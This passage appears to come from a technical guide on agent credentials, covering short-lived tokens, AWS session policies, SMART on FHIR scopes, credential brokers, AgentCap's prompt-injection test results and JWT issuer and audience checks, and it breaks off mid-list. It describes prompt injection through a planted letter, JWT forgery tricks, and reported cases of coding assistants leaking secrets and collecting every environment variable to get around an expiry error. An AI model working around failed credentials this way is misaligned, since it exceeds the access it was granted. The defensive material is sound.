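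NIST is at an earlier stage. In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asks basic questions, such as what information an agent's identity should include and whether that identity should be fixed or last only for one task. It also asks about logs, prompt injection and ways to prevent a party from later denying what it did. NIST took comments until 2 April and received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a November conference session. The listing also mentions a planned project to demonstrate how agents can identify themselves and obtain permission. On the project's own page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST has published a summary of the comments but is still asking for feedback on the project's scope and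 on whether a demonstration would be the best form for it.

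## What do short-lived session credentials limit?

The token that names both Rao and the assistant also has an expiry time. Once it expires, the records service refuses it, no matter who presents it or what the model has read. This token is a session credential, which an authorization server issues for a single task or session and which expires within minutes or hours. Many agents instead use a fixed key, which works until somebody replaces it.

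### From issue to expiry

Suppose Rao asks for the summary of p-17 at 10:00, and the clinic's session credentials last 15 minutes.

1. **Issue.** The harness authenticates itself and requests a credential for reading p-17. The authorization server checks that Rao is logged in and that this assistant may act for Rao, then issues a credential that expires at 10:15.
2. **Use.** The harness attaches the credential to each request. The records service checks the expiry time and the credential's limits, and then looks up Rao in the access control list for p-17.
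3. **Renewal.** If the task is still running at 10:14, the harness asks for a new credential. The authorization server may repeat the checks it made at 10:00 or skip them.
4. **Expiry.** At 10:15 the records service starts refusing the old credential. Nobody has to remember to do anything.
5. **Revocation.** If Rao reports a stolen laptop at 10:05, the clinic wants the credential to stop working immediately. The authorization server then has to inform the records service, or the records service has to ask.

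### How long a stolen credential works

If a thief copies a credential at a random moment in its lifetime, an average of half that lifetime remains before it expires. That is 7.5 minutes for a 15-minute credential and 45 days for a 90-day one, which is 8,640 times as long.

The difference is even larger when a credential leaks into a log or a file that an attacker finds later. After a delay *d*, the probability that a leaked credential with lifetime *L* still works is 1 − *d*/*L*, or zero once *d* exceeds *L*. After one day, a 90-day credential has about a 99% chance of still working, while a 15-minute one has already expired. But the lifetime hardly matters if the attacker stays inside the harness and can copy each new credential as it arrives.

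Even 7.5 minutes is a long time for a program. An agent that makes 10 calls a second can make 9,000 calls in 15 minutes, and a thief with the average 7.5 minutes can make 4,500. If each call returns one record and the credential opens all of the clinic's 50,000 records, the thief can copy 9% of them. In general, the number of records a thief can copy is at most

min(*n*, *r* · *t*),

where *n* is the number of records the credential covers, *r* is the number of records the service will release per second, and *t* is the time left. A short lifetime reduces only *t*. A rate limit of one record every five seconds would reduce the 4,500 records to 90. (The limit should count records instead of calls, because one search can return hundreds.) With a session policy that covers only p-17, *n* is 1. The thief still gets p-17, probably within a second, and no practical lifetime would prevent that.

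### AWS: a session narrower than its role

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing and storage, issues temporary credentials through its Security Token Service. A program usually gets them by taking on a role, a set of permissions that an administrator has defined in advance. According to AWS's *AssumeRole*, the program receives an access key ID, a secret access key and a security token. AWS lists these lifetimes for the operations that issue such credentials:

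| Operation | Shortest | Default | Longest | Accepts a session policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssumeRole, including its versions for outside logins | 15 minutes | 1 hour | The role's own maximum | Yes |
| GetFederationToken | 15 minutes | 12 hours | 36 hours | Yes |
| GetSessionToken | 15 minutes | 12 hours | 36 hours | No |

The figures for the last two operations apply to ordinary AWS users. For the account's root user, who has full rights, the default and maximum lifetimes are both 1 hour. An administrator can set a role's maximum lifetime as high as 12 hours. If a developer keeps the default lifetime, a thief can use a stolen credential for 30 minutes on average, four times as long as with AWS's minimum lifetime.

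One version of AssumeRole accepts a signed token from an outside login service, so the clinic's harness can get AWS credentials without storing a permanent AWS key. AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM* lists one advantage of temporary credentials as not having to embed a long-term secret in an application.

Suppose the clinic keeps each record as a file in AWS's storage service, and the assistant's role may read all of them. For Rao's request, the harness asks for a session of 900 seconds and passes this session policy:

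```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "s3:GetObject",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::clinic-records/p-17"
  }]
}
```

AWS gives the session only the permissions that both the role and the session policy allow, as in the intersection rule for Rao and the assistant. The session can read p-17 and nothing else. If the session policy also listed a file that the role can't read, the session still couldn't read it, because a session policy never adds permissions.

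But AWS has no record of what Rao may read unless the clinic supplies it. The role belongs to the assistant, so the harness has to check Rao's permissions before it writes the policy. It also shouldn't let the model write the policy, since a hijacked model could include every permission in the role. Session policies are optional, and if the harness doesn't send one, it gets the role's full permissions for the whole session.

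AWS also limits the session policies in a request to a total of 2,048 characters, enough to name about fifty records in the form above. This would cover the patients on a ward round, but for larger groups the clinic would have to name folders instead, which makes the permissions broader.

### SMART on FHIR: access to one patient

Health software has its own standard for narrow access, SMART App Launch, often called SMART on FHIR. It defines how an app gets permission to use FHIR, a format and interface for exchanging health records. The standards body HL7 publishes both. The current version of HL7's *SMART App Launch* guide is 2.2.0. US certification has required version 2.0.0 since 1 January 2026, according to MITRE's *ONC Certification Program*.

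If the clinic's systems followed this standard, Rao's request would begin like this:

1. Rao has p-17 open in the record system and starts the assistant from there. The record system passes the assistant a launch code for that session.
2. The harness sends the launch code to the authorization server. It also sends the address of the records service and the scopes it wants, such as `patient/Observation.rs`.
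3. The server applies the clinic's rules, perhaps asks Rao, and returns an authorization code that expires after about a minute.
4. The harness trades this code for an access token. The reply includes `"patient": "p-17"`.
5. For each request, the records service checks that the token is intended for it, hasn't expired and covers the requested data.

In the scope, `r` stands for read and `s` for search. An observation is an entry such as a laboratory result or a blood pressure reading. The prefix `patient/` limits the token to a single patient, and the launch determines which one. The assistant can't use this token to read observations about p-18, even though Rao is allowed to read that record. With `user/Observation.rs`, the assistant could read observations for every patient Rao has access to.

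The record Rao has open when the assistant starts, p-17, determines which patient's data the assistant can access. A referral letter can cause the model to request p-18, but it can't change that access. If Rao opens p-18 during the session, the assistant stays on p-17, so the harness should show clearly which patient a summary describes.

HL7 explains that the user's own permissions always limit these scopes, and that neither SMART nor FHIR defines those permissions. The clinic therefore still needs its access control lists. Scopes can also cover more than the task requires. An app that only records blood pressure needs `patient/Observation.c` (`c` stands for create), which also lets it add any other kind of observation. HL7's example scope for reading all of a patient's data is `patient/*.cruds`, which also lets the app create, update and delete data. `patient/*.rs` would be enough for reading,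 though the asterisk would still cover any kind of data the server adds in future, such as genetic results.

### What undoes a short lifetime

HL7 recommends that access tokens last no more than an hour. An app can receive a refresh token, which it exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. ONC, the US health IT office, requires certified record systems to give "confidential" apps, meaning apps that can store a secret securely, refresh tokens that last at least three months (*Standardized API for patient and population services*, 2025).

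If the harness stores the access token and the refresh token in the same place, a thief can take both. The refresh token then matters far more than the access token's one-hour limit. A confidential app has to authenticate when it uses a refresh token, so the thief would also need the app's secret, which the harness may keep in the same place.

HL7 recommends that apps use each refresh token only once and that servers cancel an app's authorization if anyone presents the same one twice. Suppose a thief copies the assistant's refresh token and uses it at 10:20. The server gives the thief a new access token and a new refresh token. At 11:00 the harness presents the old refresh token, and the server cancels the authorization. The thief has had access for 40 minutes and keeps it until the latest access token expires, because the records service can't revoke that token. If the assistant is no longer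 in use, its harness never presents the old refresh token, and the thief can continue unnoticed.

HL7 nevertheless argues against withholding refresh tokens. If an app needs lasting access and can't get one, its developer may save the user's password and simulate a login, which is much worse. As a compromise for assistants that work only while a doctor is present, the standard offers the scope `online_access`, whose refresh token works only while the user remains online, unlike that of `offline_access`, which keeps working after the user has left. Rao's assistant needs only `online_access`.

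Automatic renewal can have the same effect as a long lifetime. If the authorization server checks only that the old credential is genuine, 95 renewals turn a 15-minute credential into a 24-hour one. In AWS, a program with temporary credentials can call AssumeRole again if its permissions allow it, so a thief may be able to start a new session before the old one ends. A session policy that permits only reading p-17 should prevent this, because AssumeRole is a different action. At each renewal, the clinic should check that Rao is still logged in, that Rao and the assistant still have their permissions, and that the task is unfinished. It should also set a time after which renewal is impossible.

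Tokens may also remain valid after someone withdraws access. If the clinic removes Rao's entry for p-17 at 10:05, a records service that relies on permissions written into the token will still allow access to the record until 10:15, when the token expires.

Checking the access control list on every request prevents this, but it doesn't help with the stolen laptop, because Rao still has permission and the token still identifies Rao. To reject that token, the service needs a list of cancelled tokens, or it has to check each token it receives with the authorization server. HL7 encourages record systems to support checks with the server.

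ONC requires certified systems to revoke an app's access within one hour of a patient's request. According to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, a system with short-lived tokens may let them expire within that hour instead of revoking them immediately. This is simple to build, but it works only if the system also cancels the refresh token. An app making 10 calls a second could still make 36,000 calls in that hour.

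### Tasks that outlast their credential

If the assistant spends eight hours overnight preparing summaries for the next day's patients, it needs 32 consecutive 15-minute credentials. Issuing them is little work, but the authorization server must be available all night. If the harness renews only at the last moment, a 10-minute outage will prevent renewal for two thirds of tasks with 15-minute credentials and one sixth of tasks with one-hour credentials. Renewing a 15-minute credential halfway through its lifetime gives the harness 7.5 minutes to try again.

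Expired credentials can cause outages. In Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, a network administrator describes a major outage at a mid-sized company after an agent kept using an expired credential. Nobody noticed until systems failed, and the company had almost no logs for non-human accounts. Better logs and an alert for failed renewals would address the cause, though a company may be tempted to issue credentials that never expire instead.

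The harness should handle renewal without involving the model. A model that receives an expiry error may look for another way to finish, as the coding assistant did when it collected every variable on the computer. The harness can pause the task, renew the credential and repeat the failed call. But the calendar service may have created the follow-up appointment just before the connection failed, so repeating the call could book the patient twice. If the harness gives each booking its own number, the calendar service can detect a repeated request and avoid a second booking.

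For the overnight job, the clinic could issue a separate credential for each patient. Each stolen credential would then expose one patient's record instead of the whole list, and a failed renewal would interrupt only one summary. Rao isn't online at night, so the clinic also has to decide whether the job runs with `offline_access` for Rao or under its own service account. Expiry stops only new requests, so a long export that began at 10:14 may continue after the credential expires at 10:15.

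### Where agents keep their secrets now

Much of the evidence on agents' credentials comes from companies that sell security products, so it warrants some caution. 1Password, which makes a password manager, surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms in May and June 2026. Help Net Security reports that 40% of the developers let agents keep access to systems and secrets after a task ended. About a quarter wrote credentials directly into scripts or configuration files, although that figure describes developers' habits in general. All of these answers are self-reported.

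*AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, a Help Net Security interview with the chief executive of Token Security, reports his company's finding that 51% of the external actions set up for agentic chatbots used hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth. The company also found that 65.4% of the chatbots had never been used but still had working credentials. Expiry would help most with the credentials of these unused chatbots, which nobody is likely to think of cancelling.

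Claude Code asks before it runs most commands. If a user chooses not to be asked again, it saves the approved command, including any password in it, in a settings file. According to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*, the security firm Apiiro found 104,185 copies of this file on the public code platform GitHub. About 1% of them (1,122 files) contained at least one secret, including the owner's password for a medical-records app's database. Apiiro didn't test whether the secrets still worked.

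GitGuardian, another security firm, counted the credentials in everything uploaded since January 2025, including files developers had since removed. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports 31,088 distinct credentials, of which 5,343, or 17%, worked when GitGuardian detected them. Few credentials with a 15-minute lifetime would still have worked by then. The number of leaks fell from 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October, and GitGuardian doesn't know why.

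Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, said that the program excludes the file from uploads when creating it, so the exposed copies must have been created by hand. GitGuardian disputes this because, in about 3,000 cases it examined, each secret was in a rule with exactly the form that the permission prompt writes. Cherny also said that Anthropic was looking for ways to prevent the leaks.

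Secrets can also leak when an agent reads them. The incident that Udinmwen describes began before the configuration file went missing. According to TechRadar's *«Jeg har lekket hemmeligheter»*, the Norwegian edition of the article, an engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed changes, and the project's instructions directed it to a file containing an access token for GitLab, where the company kept its code. The file also held production passwords, a token for the internal staff system and credentials for a business analytics service. The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, and each time it sent the contents to an outside AI service.

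The assistant later acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the credentials. The account comes from NordLayer, whose monitoring product observed the sessions, and doesn't report any misuse of the passwords. No attacker was involved, and the assistant was following the project's instructions. It needed one token, but permission to read the file gave it every secret inside. A short-lived GitLab token would have expired between sessions, but the production passwords would still have been in the file.

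### Credential brokers

A credential broker removes the need for such a file. It is a program that stores the secrets and attaches the right one to a request after the request has left the agent's environment. For the clinic it could work like this:

1. The model writes `read_record` with the argument `p-17`.
2. The harness, which holds no credential for the records service, sends the request to the broker and names the connection it wants to use.
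3. The broker checks that this agent may use the connection. It then gets a short-lived credential and attaches it to the request.
4. The records service returns the record, and the broker passes it on without the credential.

The model can't reveal a credential that neither it nor its tools can read. This matters most for an agent with a command line. 1Password is building a broker that links each credential to a particular agent and to the person who authorised it.

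In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a broker called Corvic Security Vault. They ran fixed test programs in the environment where the agent's code runs and tried to find the credential or get the vault to send it somewhere else. They searched the environment variables, 12 common locations for credential files, and the headers of a request before it left the program. They also sent requests to three "echo" websites, which return whatever they receive, so an attached credential would have been visible in the reply.

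All 16 scored probes had the expected result. A request to GitHub succeeded as an authenticated user, although the program that sent it held no credential. No credential reached the echo websites or an unrelated service that requires one. The GitHub request served as a control, because without a successful request the other results might only have shown that the network was down.

A second connection, to an economic data service called FRED, failed because the vault was set to send the key in a header and FRED requires it in the web address. FRED rejected the request, and nothing leaked. Kenney and colleagues scored this as a functional failure, separately from the 16 security probes.

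All of the authors work for Corvic AI, which makes the vault, and they describe the study as small and purposive. They didn't test redirects to other websites, a compromised destination, or a hijacked model. They say the most valuable next step would be to run an established prompt injection benchmark against the vault.

Such a model could still ask the broker to make harmful requests. Kenney and colleagues scored several threats by likelihood times impact, out of a maximum of 25. By their own judgement, the vault reduces the score for a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but the score for prompt injection only from 25 to 12. The score for a connection with too many permissions falls only from 20 to 15, because hiding a credential doesn't narrow what it permits. If the broker's credential opened every patient record, the broker would be another confused deputy, so it needs to attach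 a credential with a session policy for p-17.

A broker also gathers many secrets in one place. Kenney and colleagues cite the example of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and applications. In 2024 it detected unauthorised access to secrets its users had stored and advised them to replace their credentials. If a broker issues short-lived credentials, a thief has little time to use a stolen copy, but can keep issuing new ones after stealing the broker's own key.

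### A token for a single action

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, shorten the lifetime to seconds and tie each token to an action and a resource. In their banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and permits one call. AgentCap handles a payment in these steps:

1. The model proposes the call and declares a purpose from a fixed list, such as paying a bill.
2. A policy engine checks whether the policy permits the tool for this purpose and whether the agent has completed any required earlier step, here reading the balance. It also refuses if the new permission would form a forbidden combination with others the agent holds.
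3. The engine checks where sensitive arguments came from. The recipient must appear in trusted text, such as the user's request, and not only in a document the agent has read.
4. If everything passes, the engine signs a token for this agent, session, action and resource.
5. A gateway compares the token with the call, checks its expiry time and remaining number of calls, and forwards the call to the tool.

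In the clinic, step 3 could stop a planted letter from directing the assistant to p-18, because Rao's request mentioned only p-17. The same step would block a legitimate request for "the patient named in this letter", unless the policy treated that part of the letter as trusted. The protection also depends on which arguments the policy covers. In the banking example, the policy checks the recipient but not the amount.

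AgentCap can revoke tokens when an agent behaves suspiciously. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and every refused or abnormal call multiplies the score by 0.7. After three such calls the score is 0.274, below the limit of 0.3, so AgentCap revokes all the agent's tokens and isolates it. This limits repeated attempts, but a planted letter that provoked three refusals could also lock Rao out of the assistant.

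Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two collections of simulated prompt injection attacks, AgentDojo with 949 cases and InjecAgent with 1,054. The results were as follows, in percent:

| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded, without AgentCap | With AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6 | 5.1 | 73.6 | 74.9 |
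| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2 | 0.0 | 75.7 | 75.0 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2 | 8.6 | 74.1 | 62.2 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0 | 0.0 | 73.0 | 65.4 |

When there was no attack, AgentCap reduced the share of completed tasks by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. Issuing a token typically took 67 millionths of a second and checking one took 80, so the main drawbacks are wrongly refused calls and the work of writing the policies.

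The Virginia Tech researchers tested their own system and ran each setting once. GPT-5.4 ran with its reasoning turned off, so the results may not apply to its normal use. The researchers wrote the AgentDojo policies from the benchmark's descriptions of its tools and user tasks, and froze them before the tests. A clinic can't know its doctors' requests so precisely in advance, so it would probably see more wrongful refusals or have to write looser policies. Some of the attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o used arguments that the policies didn't cover or text not labelled as untrusted.

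These results don't show how much the short lifetime contributed, because AgentCap applies all its checks together. Some evidence comes from a smaller scripted test, in which AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls, while a simpler system that limited only the lifetime and number of calls let eight calls through before its call budget ran out. A hijacked agent's harness will request a new credential for each call the model writes, so the agent doesn't have to steal one or use it before it expires. To stop the call, a policy has to refuse to issue the credential.

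## How does a service verify a token's issuer and audience?

When Rao's assistant requests p-17, the records service takes the principal from an access token. If the service accepts a token it should have refused, it will look up the wrong person in the access control list or act for someone who isn't authorized to use it. The `verify` function in the clinic's `read_record` handler has to prevent this.

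### What a token contains

The clinic's authorization server issues its access tokens as JWTs. A JWT is a line of text in three parts, separated by full stops: a header, a set of claims and a signature. Decoded, the header and claims of Rao's token look like this:

```
{ "alg": "RS256", "typ": "at+jwt", "kid": "key-7" }

{
  "iss":       "clinic-authorization-server",
  "aud":       "records-service",
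  "sub":       "rao",
  "client_id": "clinic-harness",
  "act":       { "sub": "assistant" },
  "scope":     "records:read",
  "iat":       1791367200,
  "exp":       1791368100,
  "jti":       "c41f-0093"
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `alg` | The signing algorithm |
| `typ` | The kind of token, here an OAuth access token |
| `kid` | Which of the authorization server's keys signed the token |
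| `iss` | The issuer, the authorization server that made the token |
| `aud` | The audience, the service that should accept it |
| `sub`, `act` | The user and the agent acting for that user |
| `client_id` | The program that requested the token |
| `scope` | The class of operations it permits |
| `iat`, `exp` | The times of issue and expiry, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| `jti` | An identifier for this one token, useful in logs and for cancelling it |

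The two times are 10:00 and 10:15 UTC on 7 October 2026, 900 seconds apart. The issuer is normally a full https address, but the example shortens it to a name.

RFC 7519, the 2015 standard that defines JWTs, leaves all of its claims optional, so a token with no expiry time and no audience is still a valid JWT. RFC 9068, a 2021 standard for JWTs used as access tokens, requires `iss`, `aud`, `sub`, `client_id`, `iat`, `exp` and `jti`, and introduces the type `at+jwt`.

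The text of a JWT is only encoded, so anyone who finds the token can decode it. The clinic should keep diagnoses and other private details out of the claims.

### What the signature proves

The authorization server signs the header and claims with a private key, and the records service checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that whoever holds the private key signed exactly this text. If someone changes `rao` to `lind`, the signature no longer matches.

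A valid signature doesn't prove that the harness sent the token, because a stolen copy has the same signature. Nor does it prove that the token is current, that it was meant for the records service, or that Rao may read p-17. If the assistant requests p-18 because of a planted letter, that request will also carry a valid token.

RS256 uses a pair of keys. HS256, another common algorithm, uses one secret for both signing and checking, so every service that can check a token can also make one. If the clinic's calendar and records services shared such a secret, someone who broke into the calendar service could write tokens in Dr Lind's name and open p-19. *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2020), the IETF guide known as RFC 8725, also forbids using a memorable password as this secret. An attacker who has one token can try passwords on their own computer until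 one reproduces the signature.

### The checks in order

Until the service has verified the signature, the whole token is just text that a stranger may have written. A sound procedure for the records service is:

1. Read `iss` and look for it in the service's own list of accepted issuers. If it isn't there, refuse.
2. Take the public keys from the location that the clinic configured for this issuer, and use `kid` to choose one of them.
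3. Check that `alg` is the algorithm the clinic allows for this issuer.
4. Verify the signature.
5. Check that `iss` is exactly the name of the issuer that owns the key.
6. Check that `aud` includes this service.
7. Check the times and the type.
8. Only now look up the principal in the access control list.

In pseudocode:

```
ISSUERS = {
  "clinic-authorization-server": {
      keys:      keys_from(CONFIGURED_LOCATION),
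      algorithm: "RS256" }
}

verify(token):
    header, claims = decode(token)       # not trusted yet
    issuer = ISSUERS[claims.iss]         or refuse
    key    = issuer.keys[header.kid]     or refuse
    if header.alg != issuer.algorithm:   refuse
    if not signature_ok(token, key, issuer.algorithm):
        refuse
    if claims.iss != key.issuer:         refuse
    if "records-service" not in as_list(claims.aud):
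        refuse
    if claims.exp is missing or now >= claims.exp:
        refuse
    if header.typ != "at+jwt":           refuse
    return claims

read_record(args, token):
    claims = verify(token)
    record = args.record_id
    if "records:read" not in words(claims.scope):   refuse
    if not allowed(claims.sub, "read", record):     refuse
    if not allowed(claims.act.sub, "read", record): refuse
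    return fetch(record)
```

The clinic has to configure where the service gets the keys because a JWT's header can contain an address for them. If the service used that address, an attacker could sign a token with their own key and put the address of the matching public key in the header, and the service would find the signature valid. Sheffer and colleagues add that the download can itself be an attack, since it makes the service send a request to an address the attacker chose, possibly inside the clinic's network. The `kid` value can also be dangerous if the service pastes it into a database query.

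The service usually keeps a copy of the public keys to avoid downloading them for every request. When the clinic replaces a key on schedule, it should leave the old public key in place for at least 15 minutes so that tokens already issued can expire. If the private key is stolen, the clinic should remove the public key immediately, but a service that refreshes its copy once a day could keep accepting forged tokens for up to a day.

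The service must choose the signature algorithm itself, because some JWT libraries trusted the token's `alg` value and were open to two attacks. In the first, an attacker changed `alg` to `none`, and the library accepted the token without checking any signature. In the second, the attacker changed RS256 to HS256 and signed the token using the server's public key, which anyone can get, as the shared secret. The library then used the same public key as the HS256 secret, so the signature matched. To prevent the second attack, Sheffer and colleagues require each key to work with exactly one algorithm.

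The second `iss` check is redundant in this code because the first lookup already requires an exact match. It matters in some services that pool the keys of all their issuers and choose one by `kid` alone, since one issuer could then sign a token with another issuer's name in it. The match must be exact because a test for whether `iss` begins with `clinic-authorization-server` would also accept `clinic-authorization-server-test`.

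A similar mistake is easy to make when checking the audience. RFC 7519 allows `aud` to be a single name or a list of names. In Python, `"records-service" in aud` matches only a whole entry if `aud` is a list, but matches any part of the name if `aud` is a single name, so it would accept a token whose `aud` is `"old-records-service"`. In the pseudocode, `as_list` avoids this by turning a single name into a list with one entry.

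RFC 7519 permits a small allowance for clocks that disagree when a service checks a token's times, usually no more than a few minutes. A 15-minute token works for 16 minutes with a one-minute allowance and for 20 minutes with a five-minute allowance, which is a third longer than the clinic intended.

The service should also identify each user by issuer and subject together. Suppose the clinic merges with another that has its own authorization server, and both employ a Dr Rao whose `sub` is `rao`. If the records service accepts both issuers but looks up only `rao`, each doctor gets access to the other's patient records.

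### Four genuine tokens that must fail

Forged tokens are the easy case, because the signature check refuses them. More instructive are tokens with a correct signature from the server that issued them. Suppose someone presents these four to the records service:

| Token | Relevant values | Check that refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| For the calendar service | `aud` is `calendar-service` | Audience |
| From the test environment | `iss` is `clinic-test-server`, `aud` is `records-service` | Issuer |
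| Expired | `exp` is 10:15, and the time is 10:20 | Expiry |
| Identity token | `typ` is `JWT`, and there is no `scope` | Type, and usually audience |

Without the audience check, the calendar service, or anyone who broke into it, could use Rao's token to read Rao's patients' records. The scope might prevent this if the token's only scope is `appointments:create`. But two services can easily both have a scope called `read`, and the records service would then accept a `read` scope meant for the calendar service.

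The token from the test environment is worse because developers often fill such an environment with invented users and let anyone log in as any of them. A developer, or an intruder on a poorly protected test server, could get a token whose `sub` is `lind` and use it to open the real p-19. A service might accept this token if it fetches the keys from whatever address is in `iss`. Such a service would also accept tokens from anyone who can set up a website.

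Without the expiry check, any token that leaked into a log or backup would work until the clinic changed its signing key.

An OpenID Connect identity token shows a program that Rao has logged in, but it does not give permission to call a service. Its audience is the program, here `clinic-harness`, so the service's audience check normally rejects it also. If the clinic has used the same name for the program and the service, the audience check accepts the token and the type check has to reject it. If no check rejects it, a handler that treats a missing scope as "no restriction" would let the holder do everything Rao may do. An identity token may also be easier to steal, since programs sometimes log it as user information.

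The clinic should keep these four tokens as automated tests. In daily use, a `verify` function with no audience check behaves exactly like a correct one, because the harness sends it only the right tokens. Each test token should have a single defect. If the calendar token has also expired, the test will pass even if somebody has deleted the audience check, because the service will refuse the token for being expired. To have only one defect, the test version of the identity token needs the audience `records-service`.

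### Substitution and confusion between kinds of token

The calendar service could take a token it legitimately received and present it to another service, which RFC 8725 calls a substitution attack. Agents make this more likely because they send tokens to many services, some run by outside companies. Suppose the clinic's assistant also uses a dictation service, and the harness sends that service Rao's token. If the dictation company is dishonest, or an attacker has broken into it, the audience check in the records service keeps the company from using that token to read Rao's patients' records.

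The audience check can only distinguish between services that have different audience names. If every service at the clinic accepts the audience `clinic`, a service that receives Rao's token can use it at any other. Similarly, if a token's `aud` lists both the records service and the calendar service, either can use it at the other. Using a separate token for each service avoids this and also keeps the scopes apart. The harness gets these tokens by naming the service in each request to the authorization server.

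*RFC 10070* (Jones), which the IETF published in November 2026, corrects several OAuth standards whose rules for audience values left a security vulnerability. The correction concerns the JWTs that a program uses to authenticate itself to an authorization server. It does not change the check in the records service.

One form of substitution is using one kind of JWT in place of another, as with the identity token. An authorization server may issue access tokens, identity tokens and logout notices, all with the same issuer and perhaps the same key. Sheffer and colleagues require the validation rules for each kind to reject all the others. Their suggestions include giving each kind its own type, required claims, keys, audience or even issuer.

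Explicit types are the cleanest of these methods, but designers had to improvise before they were introduced. For example, a logout notice in OpenID Connect must not contain a claim called `nonce`, so that it fails the rules for identity tokens. Many older kinds of token still have no useful type, so the protection is uneven. The records service can require `at+jwt` and so refuse identity tokens, but a program that expects an identity token often ignores the type and might accept an access token. If the clinic's authorization server is too old to issue `at+jwt`, the records service has to rely on the audience or on a claim that only access tokens contain.

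### What the replacement for RFC 8725 changes

*JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2026), a draft replacement for RFC 8725 with the same title, keeps most of these rules and adds attacks that have become known since 2020. The IETF's list of the working group's documents, *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)*, shows revision 4 waiting for changes in June. Revision 10, the newest, is dated 21 August 2026 and includes corrections from the steering group that approves standards. RFC 8725 remains in force until the IETF publishes the replacement.

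The draft changes little about issuer and audience. RFC 8725 requires an `aud` claim if an issuer makes tokens for more than one service, and the draft extends this to an issuer that may do so in the future. This is sensible because, for example, a clinic that starts with only a records service will probably add a calendar later, when its existing code may not check for an audience.

The draft also describes how a service could confuse a program with a user. When the clinic's nightly job requests a token for itself, `sub` typically contains the job's own client identifier, because no user is involved. If an authorization server let someone register a program under the identifier `rao`, that program's token would have the same subject as the doctor's. The server should keep user and client identifiers distinct, or the service needs another way to tell users and programs apart.

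Most of the additions concern mistakes in JWT libraries:

- Some programs had a list of forbidden algorithms that included `none`, but elsewhere read algorithm names without regard to capital letters. An attacker could write `noNE`, which wasn't on the list, and still skip the signature check. The draft advises libraries to list what they permit instead, much as ScopeGate's author did after the payment of NaN.
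- A JWT can be encrypted instead of signed. Anyone who knows a service's public encryption key can encrypt a token for it, so successful decryption says nothing about who wrote the claims. Some libraries nevertheless reported it in the same way as a valid signature. Under the draft, libraries must let the service distinguish the two.
- Some libraries accept signed data in two formats. If a program verifies the signature using one format and then extracts the claims as if the text were in the other, an attacker can arrange for it to read claims that nobody signed. The draft requires a service to refuse any token containing characters other than letters, digits, dashes, underscores and full stops.
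- An encrypted token can overload a service, either by demanding an enormous number of calculations or by expanding to a huge size when the service unpacks it. The draft recommends limits on both, and mentions one library that stops at 250 kilobytes.

The clinic uses only signed tokens, so its records service can refuse all encrypted ones and avoid the second and fourth problems entirely.

The draft also drops RFC 8725's statement that `none` is "perfectly acceptable" in some cases where the connection itself protects the token. Libraries must not accept tokens that use `none` unless the developer explicitly allows it. If a token contains an address and the service has no list of permitted addresses, the draft now requires the service to check where the address leads. Otherwise, an attacker could register an ordinary-looking domain name that points back to the service's own machine, and the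 service would fetch its own private files.

The draft also expands the advice on types. A `typ` of plain `JWT`, which RFC 7519 originally recommended, doesn't distinguish one kind of token from another. Requiring a specific type would break an existing system, because older programs leave the field out. A safer first step is to check the type only when it is present. The draft says that `at+jwt` and `application/at+jwt` mean the same thing, so a real version of the clinic's `verify` should accept both.

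### Asking the issuer about each token

All of these checks can run inside the records service. The alternative is introspection, which RFC 7662 defines. The service sends the token to the authorization server, which replies whether the token is active. If it is, the reply can include details such as the user, scope and expiry time. Introspection also works for non-JWT tokens that only the authorization server can interpret.

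| | Local verification | Introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled token | Works until it expires | Fails at the next request |
| Extra delay | Very little | A trip to the authorization server |
| Authorization server is down | Existing tokens still work | The service has to refuse everything |
| What the issuer learns | When it issued the token | When each service uses it |

After Rao reported the laptop stolen at 10:05, introspection would lock the thief out almost immediately. But a busy agent's 9,000 calls in 15 minutes would also mean 9,000 queries to the authorization server. The records service can cache each response for 30 seconds, which cuts this to about 30 queries and gives the thief at most an extra half minute. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for a clinic. The service could also verify tokens locally for reads and query the server before any change to a record.

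Introspection handles some of the four test tokens automatically. The records service checks tokens only with the clinic's own authorization server, which doesn't recognise the test environment's token and reports the expired one as inactive. The calendar token, however, is active. Under RFC 7662, the server should take account of which service is making the request, but the records service should still compare the audience in the reply with its own name, and refuse the token if they don't match or the reply doesn't include an audience.

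A third option is for the issuer to publish a list of cancelled tokens that services download. In June 2026, the IETF's standard for such lists, Token Status List, was awaiting publication. At one bit per token, a list covering a million tokens takes up 125 kilobytes before compression. Such lists suit credentials that last for months. They help with 15-minute tokens only if services download them every minute or so, because a service that downloads the list hourly will usually learn of a cancellation after the token has expired.

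### Tying a token to its holder

Suppose a thief copies Rao's token from a log at 10:05 and sends it to the records service from another computer. The token passes every check because its signature is valid, it comes from the clinic's issuer, its audience is the records service, and it has ten minutes left. The audience limits which services accept a bearer token, but not who may use it.

DPoP, which RFC 9449 defines, ties the token to a private key that the harness never sends to anyone:

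1. The harness creates a pair of keys.
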